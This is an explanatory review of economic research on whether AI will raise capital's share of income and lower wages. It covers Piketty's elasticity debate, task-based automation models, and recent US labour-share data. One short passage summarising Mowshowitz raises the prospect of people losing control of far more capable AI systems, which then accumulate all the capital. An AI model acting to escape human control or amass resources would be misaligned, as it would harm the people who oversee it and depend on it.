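It follows that capital's share will rise, and Piketty saw no self-correcting mechanism that would stop it. *What's Wrong with Capital in the Twenty-First Century's Model?* (Raval, 2019) illustrates the savings premise with an economy that saves 12 per cent of income. If growth slows from 3 to 1 per cent a year, capital grows from 4 to 12 times yearly income. Piketty put the elasticity between 1.3 and 1.6, which by the share formula would raise an initial capital share of 30 per cent to between 39 and 45 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the share would fall to 10 per cent.

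Critics have also questioned the premise that people will keep saving the same fraction of their net income as growth slows. But the premise about how easily capital can replace labor matters more, because it determines whether extra capital raises capital's share of income.

Piketty's evidence that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one came from long historical records. In Britain and France, capital was low relative to income in the middle of the twentieth century and high before and after. Capital's share of income fell and recovered along with the amount of capital. If capital and labour were complements, the share should have been unusually large while capital was scarce. Raval applied the same reasoning to data for France, Germany, Britain and the United States and got an elasticity of 1.34, within Piketty's range.

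This method works only if technology did not shift demand between capital and labour at the same time. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that, for any elasticity, some path of technical change would produce the same history of capital and its share. Raval's estimates for American manufacturing from 1970 to 2010 depend heavily on what he assumed about technical change. Assuming that it favoured neither capital nor labour, he estimated an elasticity of 1.9. When he let it favour one of them at a steady rate, the estimate fell to 0.56, with a margin of error wide enough to include 1.

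Piketty also measured capital by its market value, which can change while the machines stay the same. If investors fear that a government will nationalise a factory, for example, its value falls but its output does not. When Raval removed capital gains from the figures, the mid-century dip in capital disappeared in all four countries. In the three European countries, capital had grown relative to output between 1910 and 1950.

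### Gross and net shares

Piketty's elasticity is also hard to compare with other estimates because he measured income net of depreciation, while most economists measure it gross. The gross capital share is owners' income before depreciation, divided by total income before depreciation. The net share is the same ratio with depreciation subtracted from both amounts. An industry that runs on short-lived software can have a high gross share and a low net one, because its owners must keep buying new software.

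Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, showed how the two elasticities are related:

net elasticity = gross elasticity × (net capital share ÷ gross capital share)

The net elasticity is always lower than the gross one. Suppose capital depreciates by 5 per cent a year. If its gross return falls from 10 to 8 per cent, a drop of a fifth, its net return falls from 5 to 3 per cent, a drop of two-fifths. Using American data for 2013, Rognlie calculated that the net elasticity was about 0.74 times the gross one. Accumulation would therefore raise capital's net share only if the gross elasticity were above about 1.35.

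Net shares are a better guide to who gains than gross shares, because nobody can consume the money spent on replacing equipment. Economists have often preferred gross figures because, as the growth theorist Robert Solow recalled in a comment on Rognlie's paper (Solow 2015), they suspected that recorded depreciation depended more on accounting conventions and tax rules than on the condition of the machines. Depreciation is also hard to measure for AI chips, since estimates of how long they last differ so much.

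### The evidence against easy substitution

Rognlie found that housing accounted for the whole long-run increase in capital's net share of income in seven large rich economies. Housing's contribution grew from about 3 percentage points of income in 1950 to nearly 10 by 2010, while the contribution of all other capital fell until the 1970s and then only partly recovered. Much of the income from housing is rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay to themselves, so it has little to do with machines replacing workers. Rognlie attributes the increase to scarcer land and higher building costs, with people not cutting back enough on housing to offset the higher rents. If so, capital's share rose because housing was scarce, whereas Piketty's mechanism depends on capital being abundant.

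Outside housing, most of the change in capital's share of American income came from what Rognlie calls pure profit, or income beyond the normal cost of using capital. Solow thought this was Rognlie's most exciting result, but he doubted the estimates, in which pure profit was negative for most of the period. He suspected that monopoly power had grown and that, around 1980, owners had begun to take more of the proceeds at workers' expense. If so, capital's share can rise without unusual accumulation of capital.

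Data on individual factories avoid some of the problems with national totals. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, compared American manufacturing plants in places with different wages. Because the plants' technology might itself affect local wages, the researchers relied on wage differences with other causes, such as a pleasant climate that attracts workers. They estimated that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor within a plant was between 0.3 and 0.5.

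When wages rise, customers also switch to goods from plants that use more machinery, which makes substitution easier across the economy than inside one plant. In its simplest form, Oberfield and Raval's formula is:

overall elasticity = (1 − χ) × plant elasticity + χ × elasticity of demand

The elasticity of demand measures how readily customers switch between products when prices change, and χ measures how much plants differ in their mix of capital and labour. χ is 0 if all plants use the same mix, and 1 if some use only capital and the rest only labour. When customers' switching between products is included, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour for American manufacturing as a whole was between 0.5 and 0.7. Allowing for the invention of new production methods moved it closer to 1 but not above it.

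The exact elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is still uncertain, but neither of two reviews of the literature supports a value above 1. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and put the long-run elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. It found that the studies disagreed mainly because of their different assumptions about technical change. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues) collected 3,186 estimates with an average of 0.9, which fell to 0.3 after correcting for publication bias and two problems of method.

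Raval calculates that Piketty's range is 1.7 to 2.1 in gross terms, compared with a median of 0.54 in the studies Raval reviewed. The main recent exception to the low estimates is Karabarbounis and Neiman's figure of 1.25, which they estimated from differences between countries in the price of capital goods. Even that is slightly below 1 in net terms when converted with Rognlie's factor of 0.74.

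Piketty has since accepted that standard estimates are lower than his, but he objects that they typically don't measure the long run. Chirinko and Mallick's attempt at a long-run estimate ranges from 0.40 to 0.65, according to Raval. Piketty's stronger answer is that he never thought substitution was the main cause. In a 2015 extract in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*, he said the standard model would need an elasticity slightly above 1 to fit the data, but that this was "certainly not" the right explanation. He pointed instead to weaker unions and to investors who can play countries off against each other. In 2017, in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, he added property prices and laws that favour owners.

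Accepting that defence means abandoning much of the book's argument. If capital's share rose because of laws and bargaining power, different laws could lower it again, and accumulating capital would not necessarily raise it. The book had described the many uses of capital, and the high elasticity they imply, as perhaps its most important lesson up to that point.

### Whether full automation would make Piketty right

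In December 2025 Trammell and Patel argued that Piketty was wrong about the past but would probably be right about a fully automated future. Two of their arguments about the past don't depend on estimating an elasticity. First, inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input. Second, if capital could easily replace labour, accumulation alone could have kept the economy growing, and each improvement in technology could have permanently raised the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

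Trammell and Patel argue that labour would stop being a bottleneck once machines could do all the work. More robots would remain useful without more people to work alongside them, so the return on capital would no longer fall fast enough to limit its owners' share of income, which would approach 100 per cent. They accept that labour's share might rise instead if AI were very productive but some important work still needed people, because demand for those people would soar.

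Past estimates cannot refute this argument, because they describe how firms replaced people with machines that already existed. Piketty saw no reason why future technologies should have the same elasticity as past ones. He thought it had been well below 1 in farming societies, where most capital was land. Land was much more plentiful in the United States than in Europe in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, yet its total value relative to income was lower there.

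But the estimates do count against the idea that the elasticity rises steadily as automation spreads. Oberfield and Raval found that it fell slightly in American manufacturing between 1972 and 2007, while factories were introducing computers and robots. Labour's share of manufacturing income still fell. They attribute this to technical change that favoured capital, and found that faster accumulation could not explain it. New technology can therefore reduce labour's share while capital and labour remain complements.

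Oberfield and Raval's formula also suggests how the elasticity could eventually rise above 1. If some firms used only machines and competed with others that used only people, χ would be 1 and the overall elasticity would equal the elasticity of demand. Capital and labour would then be gross substitutes if customers switched readily to whichever product was cheaper, even if no individual firm could change its methods. If customers insisted on human teachers or cooks, the elasticity could stay low however capable the machines were.

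Trammell and Patel build a similar condition into their definition of full automation. In notes that Trammell added in January 2026, full automation means that machines can make every good or service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. An elasticity above 1 is hard to avoid under that definition. It is uncertain whether an economy will ever meet the definition, and data on past substitution are little help in predicting this. A rising growth rate would be one sign that an economy had met it, since they expect each improvement in technology to raise the growth rate once labour is no longer a bottleneck.

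### A higher share or nearly all of income

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could make it easier to substitute capital for labour and raise capital's share of income. But he points out that a share that rises to 60 or 70 per cent is very different from one that approaches 100 per cent. He sees two ways the share could approach 100 per cent: capital and labour become perfect substitutes, or capital grows without limit.

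Perfect substitution between capital and labour would not by itself make labour worthless. Piketty notes that with an infinite elasticity of substitution, what an extra worker adds to output doesn't depend on the amount of capital. A worker would earn about what it cost to have a machine do the same job. Labour's share would approach zero only as machines multiplied or became very cheap.

Albrecht's point about unlimited growth is more important. People will keep adding to their capital only while it earns enough to cover depreciation and reward them for saving instead of spending. AI hardware might lose 30 per cent of its value a year, mostly because better hardware replaces it. If savers also want a 3 per cent return, the hardware has to earn at least 33 per cent a year before depreciation for them to keep adding to it, however much of it already exists.

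The formula can illustrate the effect of such a high hurdle with hypothetical numbers. Suppose the elasticity is 2, all capital is AI hardware that loses 30 per cent of its value a year, and it initially earns 40 per cent a year before depreciation. Owners add capital until that return falls to 33 per cent.

| | Start | Where accumulation stops |
|---|---|---|
| Value of capital | 88 | 164 |
| Total income before depreciation | 100 | 127 |
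| Income of workers | 65 | 73 |
| Income of owners before depreciation | 35 | 54 |
| Depreciation | 26 | 49 |
| Income of owners after depreciation | 9 | 5 |
| Gross capital share | 35% | 42% |
| Net capital share | 12% | 6% |

Capital's gross share rises while its net share halves, because owners spend almost everything they earn on new chips to replace old ones. The gross figures alone would therefore be misleading evidence that owners were taking over the economy.

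Albrecht's hurdle does not hold for ever, though. Newer chips do more work for the same money, and in the formula more productive capital counts as more capital, so a company that only replaces its chips still ends up with more effective capital. If progress stopped, chips would no longer become obsolete, and the hurdle would fall to about 8 per cent, using Albrecht's figure of 5 per cent for physical wear. In the example, the gross return can never fall below 14 per cent, because machines can produce something even without workers. Owners would then keep accumulating capital without limit, and even their net share of income would approach 100 per cent.

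Inputs that nobody can manufacture, such as land, may be a more lasting obstacle. Trammell and Patel say that natural resources, excluding urban land, now receive at most 5 per cent of income, but that their share could approach 100 per cent if robot factories and solar panels filled the world. Property owners would still receive most income, but they would own land rather than machines.

New products could also keep labour scarce. In January 2026 Trammell added that a continuing shift towards new goods might slow or even block growth driven by capital, although he thought it unlikely to do so permanently. Patel doubted that human work would remain a bottleneck, saying he didn't see why sports and restaurants would delay the building of a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that would collect a star's energy. That is a fair point about growth, but labour's share of income also depends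 on what owners buy. Labour could keep a large share if owners spent most of their money on human athletes and cooks, and its share would shrink towards zero only if they kept putting most of their income into things that machines make.

A tiny labour share would not by itself end wage labour. If total income grew a hundredfold while labour's share fell from 60 to 2 per cent, workers would earn more than three times as much as before, and most people might still live on their wages. Trammell and Patel also say that wages could be very high even under full automation.

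The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, grants that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises but thinks they left some of the most doubtful ones unstated. They assume that people will keep owning the capital and stay in control of AI systems far more capable than themselves, and that someone will enforce property rights over unlimited fortunes. He argues that if AI systems could own property, they would end up with all the capital because they would be the best investors. Capital's share could then approach 100 per cent without any person receiving the income.

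## Wages and labour's share as AI takes over tasks

Estimates of how easily capital replaces labour are averages over many kinds of work, which firms automate at different times. A haulage company may buy software to plan its routes years before it can buy a machine to unload its lorries. Economists who study automation therefore divide work into tasks and ask which ones machines can do. In their models, wages and labour's share in the long run depend mostly on whether any essential work remains that only people can do.

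### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out the standard model, in which firms give each task to workers or machines, whichever costs less. When machines take over a task, they displace the people who did it, which always lowers labour's share of the value produced. But automation also makes production cheaper, so firms sell more and need more of the work that machines can't do. New tasks in which people have an advantage raise labour's share again.

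The average wage equals labour's share multiplied by output per worker. If output per worker is 100 and labour's share is 65 per cent, the average wage is 65. If automation then cuts the share to 60 per cent, the wage rises to 72 when output per worker grows to 120, but falls to about 62 when output per worker reaches only 103. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies of the second kind "so-so" because they are just cheap enough to replace people but add little to output. Similarly, Benjamin Jones argues in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) that AI could be good for workers if it does the work it takes over vastly better than they did.

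New tasks for workers have not always kept pace with automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement of workers, especially in manufacturing, along with fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth.

New tasks might also stop helping workers altogether. Korinek and Suh (2024) point out in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that new jobs mostly recombine old mental steps. For example, someone who writes instructions for an AI system decides what result they want, reads the answer and judges whether to try again, and people did all of that long before such systems existed. A machine that could do every basic step could also do any new job made up of those steps. Korinek and Suh define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can.

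### Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages in the long run if computers could do every kind of useful work with a finite amount of compute, and the total amount of compute grew without limit. For physical work, "compute" includes the energy and machinery needed. Some jobs might still take so much compute that hiring a person would be cheaper.

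Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. If the amount of bottleneck work stayed fixed while total output kept rising, the value of one more unit of that work would rise without limit. His examples include producing energy and food, moving goods and doing science. With supplementary work, output can grow indefinitely while both the amount of work and the value of an extra unit stay within bounds. He suggests crafts, hospitality and customer support as examples.

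The term "bottleneck" confused some economists when Restrepo presented the paper. According to Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, those economists usually used the term for something AI could not do, such as a small step in a process that still needs a person. In Restrepo's sense, work remains a bottleneck even after machines learn to do it.

As compute grows, bottleneck work that only people do becomes more and more valuable, but the cost of having a computer do it stays finite. Firms start to automate the work once its value exceeds that cost. People may keep doing it alongside computers, but an hour of their time is then worth only the compute it saves, because a firm could get the same result with that much more compute.

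A worker who can do several kinds of work will therefore do the one that would take the most compute to replicate. This gives a common unit in which to add up people and computers. If all work is bottleneck work and all workers have the same skills, then in the long run:

output = A × (compute + workers × compute needed to replicate one worker)

wage = A × compute needed to replicate one worker

A is the output that one unit of compute produces. When workers differ in skill, each group has its own compute cost and its own wage. The formula relies on constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output.

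Before AGI, compute and labour multiply each other's effect, so more compute makes each worker more valuable. In the formula for output after AGI, the two are added, so more compute raises output but not wages, and labour's share tends to zero.

Compute used to replace a cleaner cannot also be used to design a drug, so using it always has a cost, which keeps wages above zero. People can also keep doing all the supplementary work, but only if the wage for it stays below the cost of automating it. They may therefore have jobs without steadily rising pay.

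### A small economy with two kinds of work

A made-up example shows how wages can rise and then fall. An economy of 100 people needs office work and repairs, and its output is the square root of the product of the two amounts. Each person can do one unit of either. At first there are no computers. Then computers can do office work, using one unit of compute per unit of work, and later they can also do repairs, using four units of compute per unit of work.

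| | No computers | Computers do office work | Computers can do both | Both, with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Output | 50 | 1,000 | 2,600 | 25,100 |
| Wage | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Labour share | 100% | 50% | 4% | 0.4% |

When computers can do only office work, everyone moves to repairs and earns ten times as much as before, because a shortage of repairs limits output. Once computers can do repairs too, no firm will pay a worker more than the value of four units of compute. Wages drop 80 per cent even though output more than doubles.

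After that, a tenfold increase in compute raises output almost tenfold but does not raise wages. If computers still could not do repairs, the same growth in compute would have raised wages from 5 to about 16.

### Why comparative advantage does not reserve work for people

The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Each gains by specializing in the goods where its advantage is largest or its disadvantage smallest. People sometimes conclude from this that there will always be essential work left for humans, however capable AI becomes.

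Restrepo explains why this does not follow. If AI did some of the bottleneck work and people did the rest, the amount AI did would keep growing while the amount people did would stay about the same. Output would then depend more and more on the human part, so moving some compute there would raise output. In the example, output is 1,000 if people do all the repairs, but 2,600 if 4,800 units of compute are moved into repairs.

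Comparative advantage still determines what people do. All 100 of them do repairs, because repairs are where they save the most compute. But computers now do repairs too, and they set the price. The same can happen in international trade. When one country is much larger than the other, it may produce both goods and determine their relative price, while only the small country specialises.

### Higher than which wages

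Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high in a world with AGI as in one without it. He imagines moving 1 per cent of workers, with the same mix of skills as everyone else, to a zone where nobody uses AI. There they could produce 1 per cent of what the whole workforce produced before AGI. In a competitive economy, they must earn at least that much outside the zone, since otherwise moving them would increase total output.

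However, the proof compares wages under AGI with wages in an economy that has no compute at all. In the example, the final wage of 1 is higher than the first column's 0.5, but a worker in the second column would see their pay fall from 5 to 1. In *Discussion*, their response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that today's economy is already partly automated, so workers could lose from full automation even if they would still be better off than in a world without computers. They add that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

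Korinek and Suh's model supports the objection. When wages collapse in the model, they fall to what workers would earn in an economy with no automation. Under their formulas and chosen starting values, the wage falls from about 1.40 to 0.50, a drop of nearly two-thirds.

In Restrepo's model, whether the loss occurs depends on what holds automation back. If compute is scarce but the methods for using it already exist, total wages rise smoothly. In the example, if computers had been able to do repairs from the start, wages would have climbed from 0.5 to 1 as compute grew, and then stopped rising. Wages reach 5 only because computers can't do repairs until late, and wages fall once they can. When the methods are missing, workers whose jobs computers can't yet do may earn a large premium and then lose it suddenly.

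The imaginary zone also needs land, energy and materials. Benzell doubts that workers could count on them, because a very powerful AI economy would need the same resources and might use them up first. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if other resources are scarce. He replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the total of wages and income from such resources would still rise. That total could rise even if wages fell, so people who own no land could still be worse off.

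Automated research could make wages grow again. In Restrepo's model, AI that also does science improves technology, which raises the output of people and computers alike. If compute grows by 30 per cent a year and ideas become harder to find at a moderate rate (his parameter for this set to 3), his formulas imply that output grows by 40 per cent a year and wages by 10 per cent. Labour's share still tends to zero even though wages keep rising.

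### How much compute it would take

Restrepo's theorem is about the long run, and the long run could be far away. He also derives an upper limit on labour's share:

labour share ≤ human compute ÷ (human compute + compute of all computers)

Human compute here is the computing power needed to replicate everyone's work. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and about 10²¹ for all existing computers combined. For 8 billion people, human compute would be between 8 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁷. Today's computers have so little power by comparison that the upper limit on labour's share is almost 100 per cent. The limit falls to one half only when computers match all human brains combined.

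| Upper limit on labour's share | Growth in compute needed | Years, if compute doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80,000-fold to 8 million-fold | 16 to 23 |
| 10% | 720,000-fold to 72 million-fold | 19 to 26 |
| 1% | 8 million-fold to 800 million-fold | 23 to 30 |

These dates are only illustrative. They assume that AGI already exists and that replacing a worker takes as much compute as running a brain. If better methods needed a thousandth of that compute, every date would come about ten years sooner. The estimate for existing computers is from 2023, so some of the growth has already happened. Labour's actual share could also fall long before the limit does.

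The main doubt is whether compute can keep doubling. Thompson and colleagues point out that microprocessors improved by 52 per cent a year around 2000 but by only 4 per cent from 2015 to 2018. Specialised AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical constraints. If progress in chips and algorithms stalled, more compute would have to come from higher spending. At 20 per cent growth a year, the limit would take 62 to 87 years to reach one half.

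Benzell and Fradkin both think it matters whether a forecast covers a century or eternity. Benzell sees a more than 90 per cent chance that labour's share falls very far within 100 years of AGI, from about 60 per cent of income to perhaps 5, 10 or 20 per cent, but a less than 10 per cent chance that it falls below 1 per cent. He thinks real wages are 70 per cent likely to be higher than today, while Fradkin initially said 80 per cent. All of these numbers are personal guesses.

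### The race between automation and investment

Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. In Korinek and Suh's model, people decide how much to save, and the outcome depends on whether they can build machines as fast as automation spreads.

In this model, a unit of capital can do as much of an automated task as a unit of labour can. A unit of labour earns more than a unit of capital as long as there is more capital per automated task than labour per remaining task. If the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this holds until machines can do 10/11, or about 91 per cent, of all tasks. Beyond that point, so few tasks remain that some people must compete with machines on automated ones, and the wage falls to what a unit of capital earns.

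Wages can start to fall before that point because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. In one example with ten units of capital per worker and tasks that are hard to substitute for each other, wages rise until machines do about four-fifths of the tasks, then drop by about 85 per cent.

More investment pushes wages back up because more capital makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

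| Scenario | Spread of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks each year, without end | grow almost as fast as output, about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | all tasks within 20 years | rise a little, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | all tasks within 5 years | collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | many tasks quickly, with some left that are much harder | collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

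If human tasks never run out, the effect of automation on wages depends on its speed. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, the economy can sustain capital growth of up to 18 per cent a year. If machines take over less than 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, faster automation makes wages grow faster. Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 per cent, investment can't keep up with automation and wages collapse.

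The paper says that labour's share tends to one in the middle range, but this appears to be a slip. Its own formulas imply that wages grow more slowly than output in that range, so the share must tend to zero.

The 9 and 18 per cent figures assume that a machine can produce half its own cost every year. If it produced only a quarter, they would drop to about 3 and 5.5 per cent, so they should not be treated as estimates for a real economy.

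Limited natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh assume that a tenth of income goes to a resource nobody can produce, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and human labour loses its scarcity value after 25. Automated research can raise wages, even after they have collapsed. Korinek and Suh do not combine the two, so their model does not show which effect would be larger.

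A government could also protect wages by slowing automation. In one simulation, a planner who wants the fastest wage growth lets automation run freely for 14 years and then holds it back. Wages keep rising, but the economy eventually produces only a tiny fraction of what it could have. Such a policy would preserve wage labour by weakening another feature of the market system, private owners' control over their machines.

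### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, ask how much automation matters while humans still do some tasks. They treat tasks as weak links, meaning that production needs all of them and an unlimited supply of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, well below 1.

Suppose AI became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a fraction s of GDP, and everything else stayed the same. With an elasticity of substitution σ below 1, output would be multiplied by:

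(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would add less than 1 per cent. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work by people accounts for a third of GDP. Making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth.

Most of the benefit would go to whoever does the other tasks. Out of a total income of 100, cognitive workers, other workers and owners of capital now receive about 33 each. If nobody changed jobs, total income would rise to 119 under the formula, but cognitive work would earn nothing because it would no longer be scarce. Other workers and owners would receive about 60 each. In practice, the displaced workers would look for other jobs and lower wages in those jobs.

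Automating all cognitive work would raise output by half if the elasticity is 0.5, and would more than triple output if the elasticity is 0.75.

Jones and Tonetti's model also shows why labour's share could go either way. Better machines lower capital's share as long as they do the same tasks as before, because the machines' output becomes abundant and cheap. Giving machines more tasks raises it. In the long run, everything depends on the last few tasks:

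| Tasks that machines can eventually do | Capital's share in the long run | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | explosive |
| All but 3% | 0% | slows to about 0.5% a year |
| Ever closer to all, but never quite | about 36% | depends on how fast machines improve |

The middle row shows nearly the opposite of Restrepo's result, although the economics is much the same. Restrepo assumes that computers can do every bottleneck task, given enough compute. If just 3 per cent of essential tasks still require people, people end up with all the income, because everything else becomes practically free. Jones and Tonetti say people may keep some tasks for decades, such as running a kindergarten classroom or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

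Data from the next few decades may not show which case applies. If machines keep improving as they have in American private business since 1950, growth follows the same path in all three cases for about 75 years, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent above its old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so in practice growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it.

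Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two groups disagree largely because economists consider weak links a serious constraint. It is hard to measure how serious they are. Jones and Tonetti estimated the pace of automation by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over since the mid-twentieth century. From these answers, they estimate that machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If automation advanced half as fast as ChatGPT judged, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

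Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, later productivity growth would have been 87 per cent lower. However, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's contribution to growth at around half. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary.

### Paying for human work because it is human

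Some work may stay with people however capable machines become, because customers want a person to do it. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas predicts that AI will make ordinary goods cheap and that people will then spend more of their income on what he calls the relational sector. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026, he described this sector as goods and services for which human involvement is part of the value. He compares the change to the move of 40 per cent of the American workforce from farms into factories and offices.

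Some experimental evidence indicates that people value human work differently. Buteau's *Lessons from Alex Imas* reports that, in research by Imas and Graelin Mandel, bids for human-made art were 44 per cent higher when the buyer would be the only one to have it. This suggests that people will pay for something rare and human, but it is weak evidence of what share of their income they would spend on such things if they were ten times richer.

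Restrepo expects the appeal of the human touch to be weaker than people think. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. He doubts that parents would refuse a sick child better medical care because a machine provided it. In his model, the human touch only raises the amount of compute needed to make up for its absence.

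This argument is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so for sport. Thompson and colleagues argue that compute cannot replace athletes, because spectators pay to see human struggle and achievement. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, yet people still follow human tournaments, which supports their view.

Korinek and Suh find that wages could keep growing even when full automation is possible, if society chooses to keep enough "nostalgic jobs" human, such as those of priests and judges. But they say such jobs might not last. If AI judges became demonstrably fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify leaving decisions to people, and customers might one day be unable to tell a robot from a person.

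A job that requires a human does not necessarily protect labour's share. Benzell's example is a Jewish ceremony in which the parents of a firstborn son give five silver coins to a member of the priestly family. No machine can replace the priest if religious authorities insist on a human. But the price is fixed at five coins, so the payment would become a tiny part of a growing economy. An athlete's pay, by contrast, can rise with fans' incomes.

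Labour's share therefore depends on whether spending on human work keeps pace with total income. If people always spent 20 per cent of their income on human services, and three-quarters of that went to the workers, labour's share could never fall below 15 per cent. But if people want only a limited number of concerts and restaurant meals, however rich they become, pay in those jobs will stop rising and labour's share will tend to zero, as Restrepo predicts.

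## What the data show about labour's share so far

American workers' share of business output is at or close to its lowest level since records began in 1947. Most of the fall happened before companies had anything like today's AI, so the low share is weak evidence that AI is replacing people. AI may have contributed to the most recent decline, but price rises and several older causes could also explain it.

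### The latest figures

Labour's share in the United States peaked at 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960, according to a chart by Phillips (2026) in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. It was still 63.9 per cent at the start of 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. By the second quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 52.8 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

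For the third quarter, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) gives an index in which the 2017 level is 100. The index stood at 93.729. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics had put the last quarter of 2025 at 53.8 per cent, when the index for that quarter was 95.247. Scaling by those two figures gives an estimate:

labour share = 93.729 × (53.8 ÷ 95.247) ≈ 52.9 per cent

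The same method gives about 53.3 per cent for the second quarter, because the bureau has revised its data upwards since September. The third quarter is therefore probably the new low, even though the 52.8 per cent in most news reports is slightly lower.

The revisions also reduce the estimated fall in labour's share over the year to the second quarter, from about 1.8 percentage points to about 1 point. In November, Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), called the past year's decline particularly steep, but he still used the 52.8 per cent figure (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). Even after revision, the share has been falling about twice as fast as its average since 2000, which is 0.4 points a year.

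### What the official measures count

The bureau's figure covers only businesses outside farming, which produce about 76 per cent of GDP, although news reports often describe it as a share of GDP or of national income. It leaves out government, non-profit organisations and the housing services that homeowners provide to themselves.

A broader measure is employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, the total income earned from producing GDP. That share fell to 49.6 per cent in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which it is below half.

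| | Bureau's labour share | Employee compensation share |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | businesses outside farming | whole economy |
| Employees' pay and benefits | included | included |
| Work of the self-employed | estimated | left out |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about 52.9% | 49.6% |

The second measure counts none of what the self-employed earn as labour income, so it doesn't show that less than half of income is a reward for work. The bureau instead assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector. If a self-employed plumber works 2,000 hours and makes $60,000, while employees average $40 an hour, the bureau records $80,000 of labour income and a $20,000 loss for capital. The second measure records no labour income until a company hires the plumber, and then it rises by the whole salary.

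These conventions affect the trend as well as the level. In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin estimated that about a third of the fall in the bureau's measure until then came from how it treated the self-employed. Owners who run their own companies can also take their earnings as profit instead of salary, often to save tax, which moves income from labour to capital in the statistics without changing who receives it.

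### Depreciation, housing and pay in shares

Neither measure subtracts depreciation, so a boom in short-lived chips can lower labour's share without making owners any richer. If AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, as Wachter and Wachter assumed, the five largest builders' extra depreciation in 2026 would be roughly $100 billion, or 0.3 per cent of GDP. That would lower the bureau's measure by only about 0.2 points.

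Housing matters more for the broader measure because it includes the rent homeowners notionally pay themselves, almost none of which is income from work. The bureau's series excludes that rent and has still fallen, so Rognlie's finding about housing cannot explain its decline.

Pay in shares is harder to classify. American statisticians generally record it as wages when employees owe income tax on the shares, which may be years after they did the work. If the shares then rise in value, the gain appears in neither measure. Eisfeldt, Falato and Xiaolan argued in *Human Capitalists* (2021) that counting such pay more fully would remove more than half of the decline in labour's share since the 1980s. The problem is probably growing, since AI companies pay many of their engineers largely in shares. But shares go mostly to highly paid staff, so counting them would do little to change the share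 of income going to other workers.

According to EconoTimes, Barr judges that changes in how statisticians assign income explain part of the decline in labour's share, but that a downward trend remains after adjusting for them.

### A decline that began before AI

Labour's share stayed roughly between 60 and 65 per cent from the Second World War until 2001. Since 2010 it has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent, according to Phillips. So at least 6 or 7 percentage points of the 11-point fall since 2000 came long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

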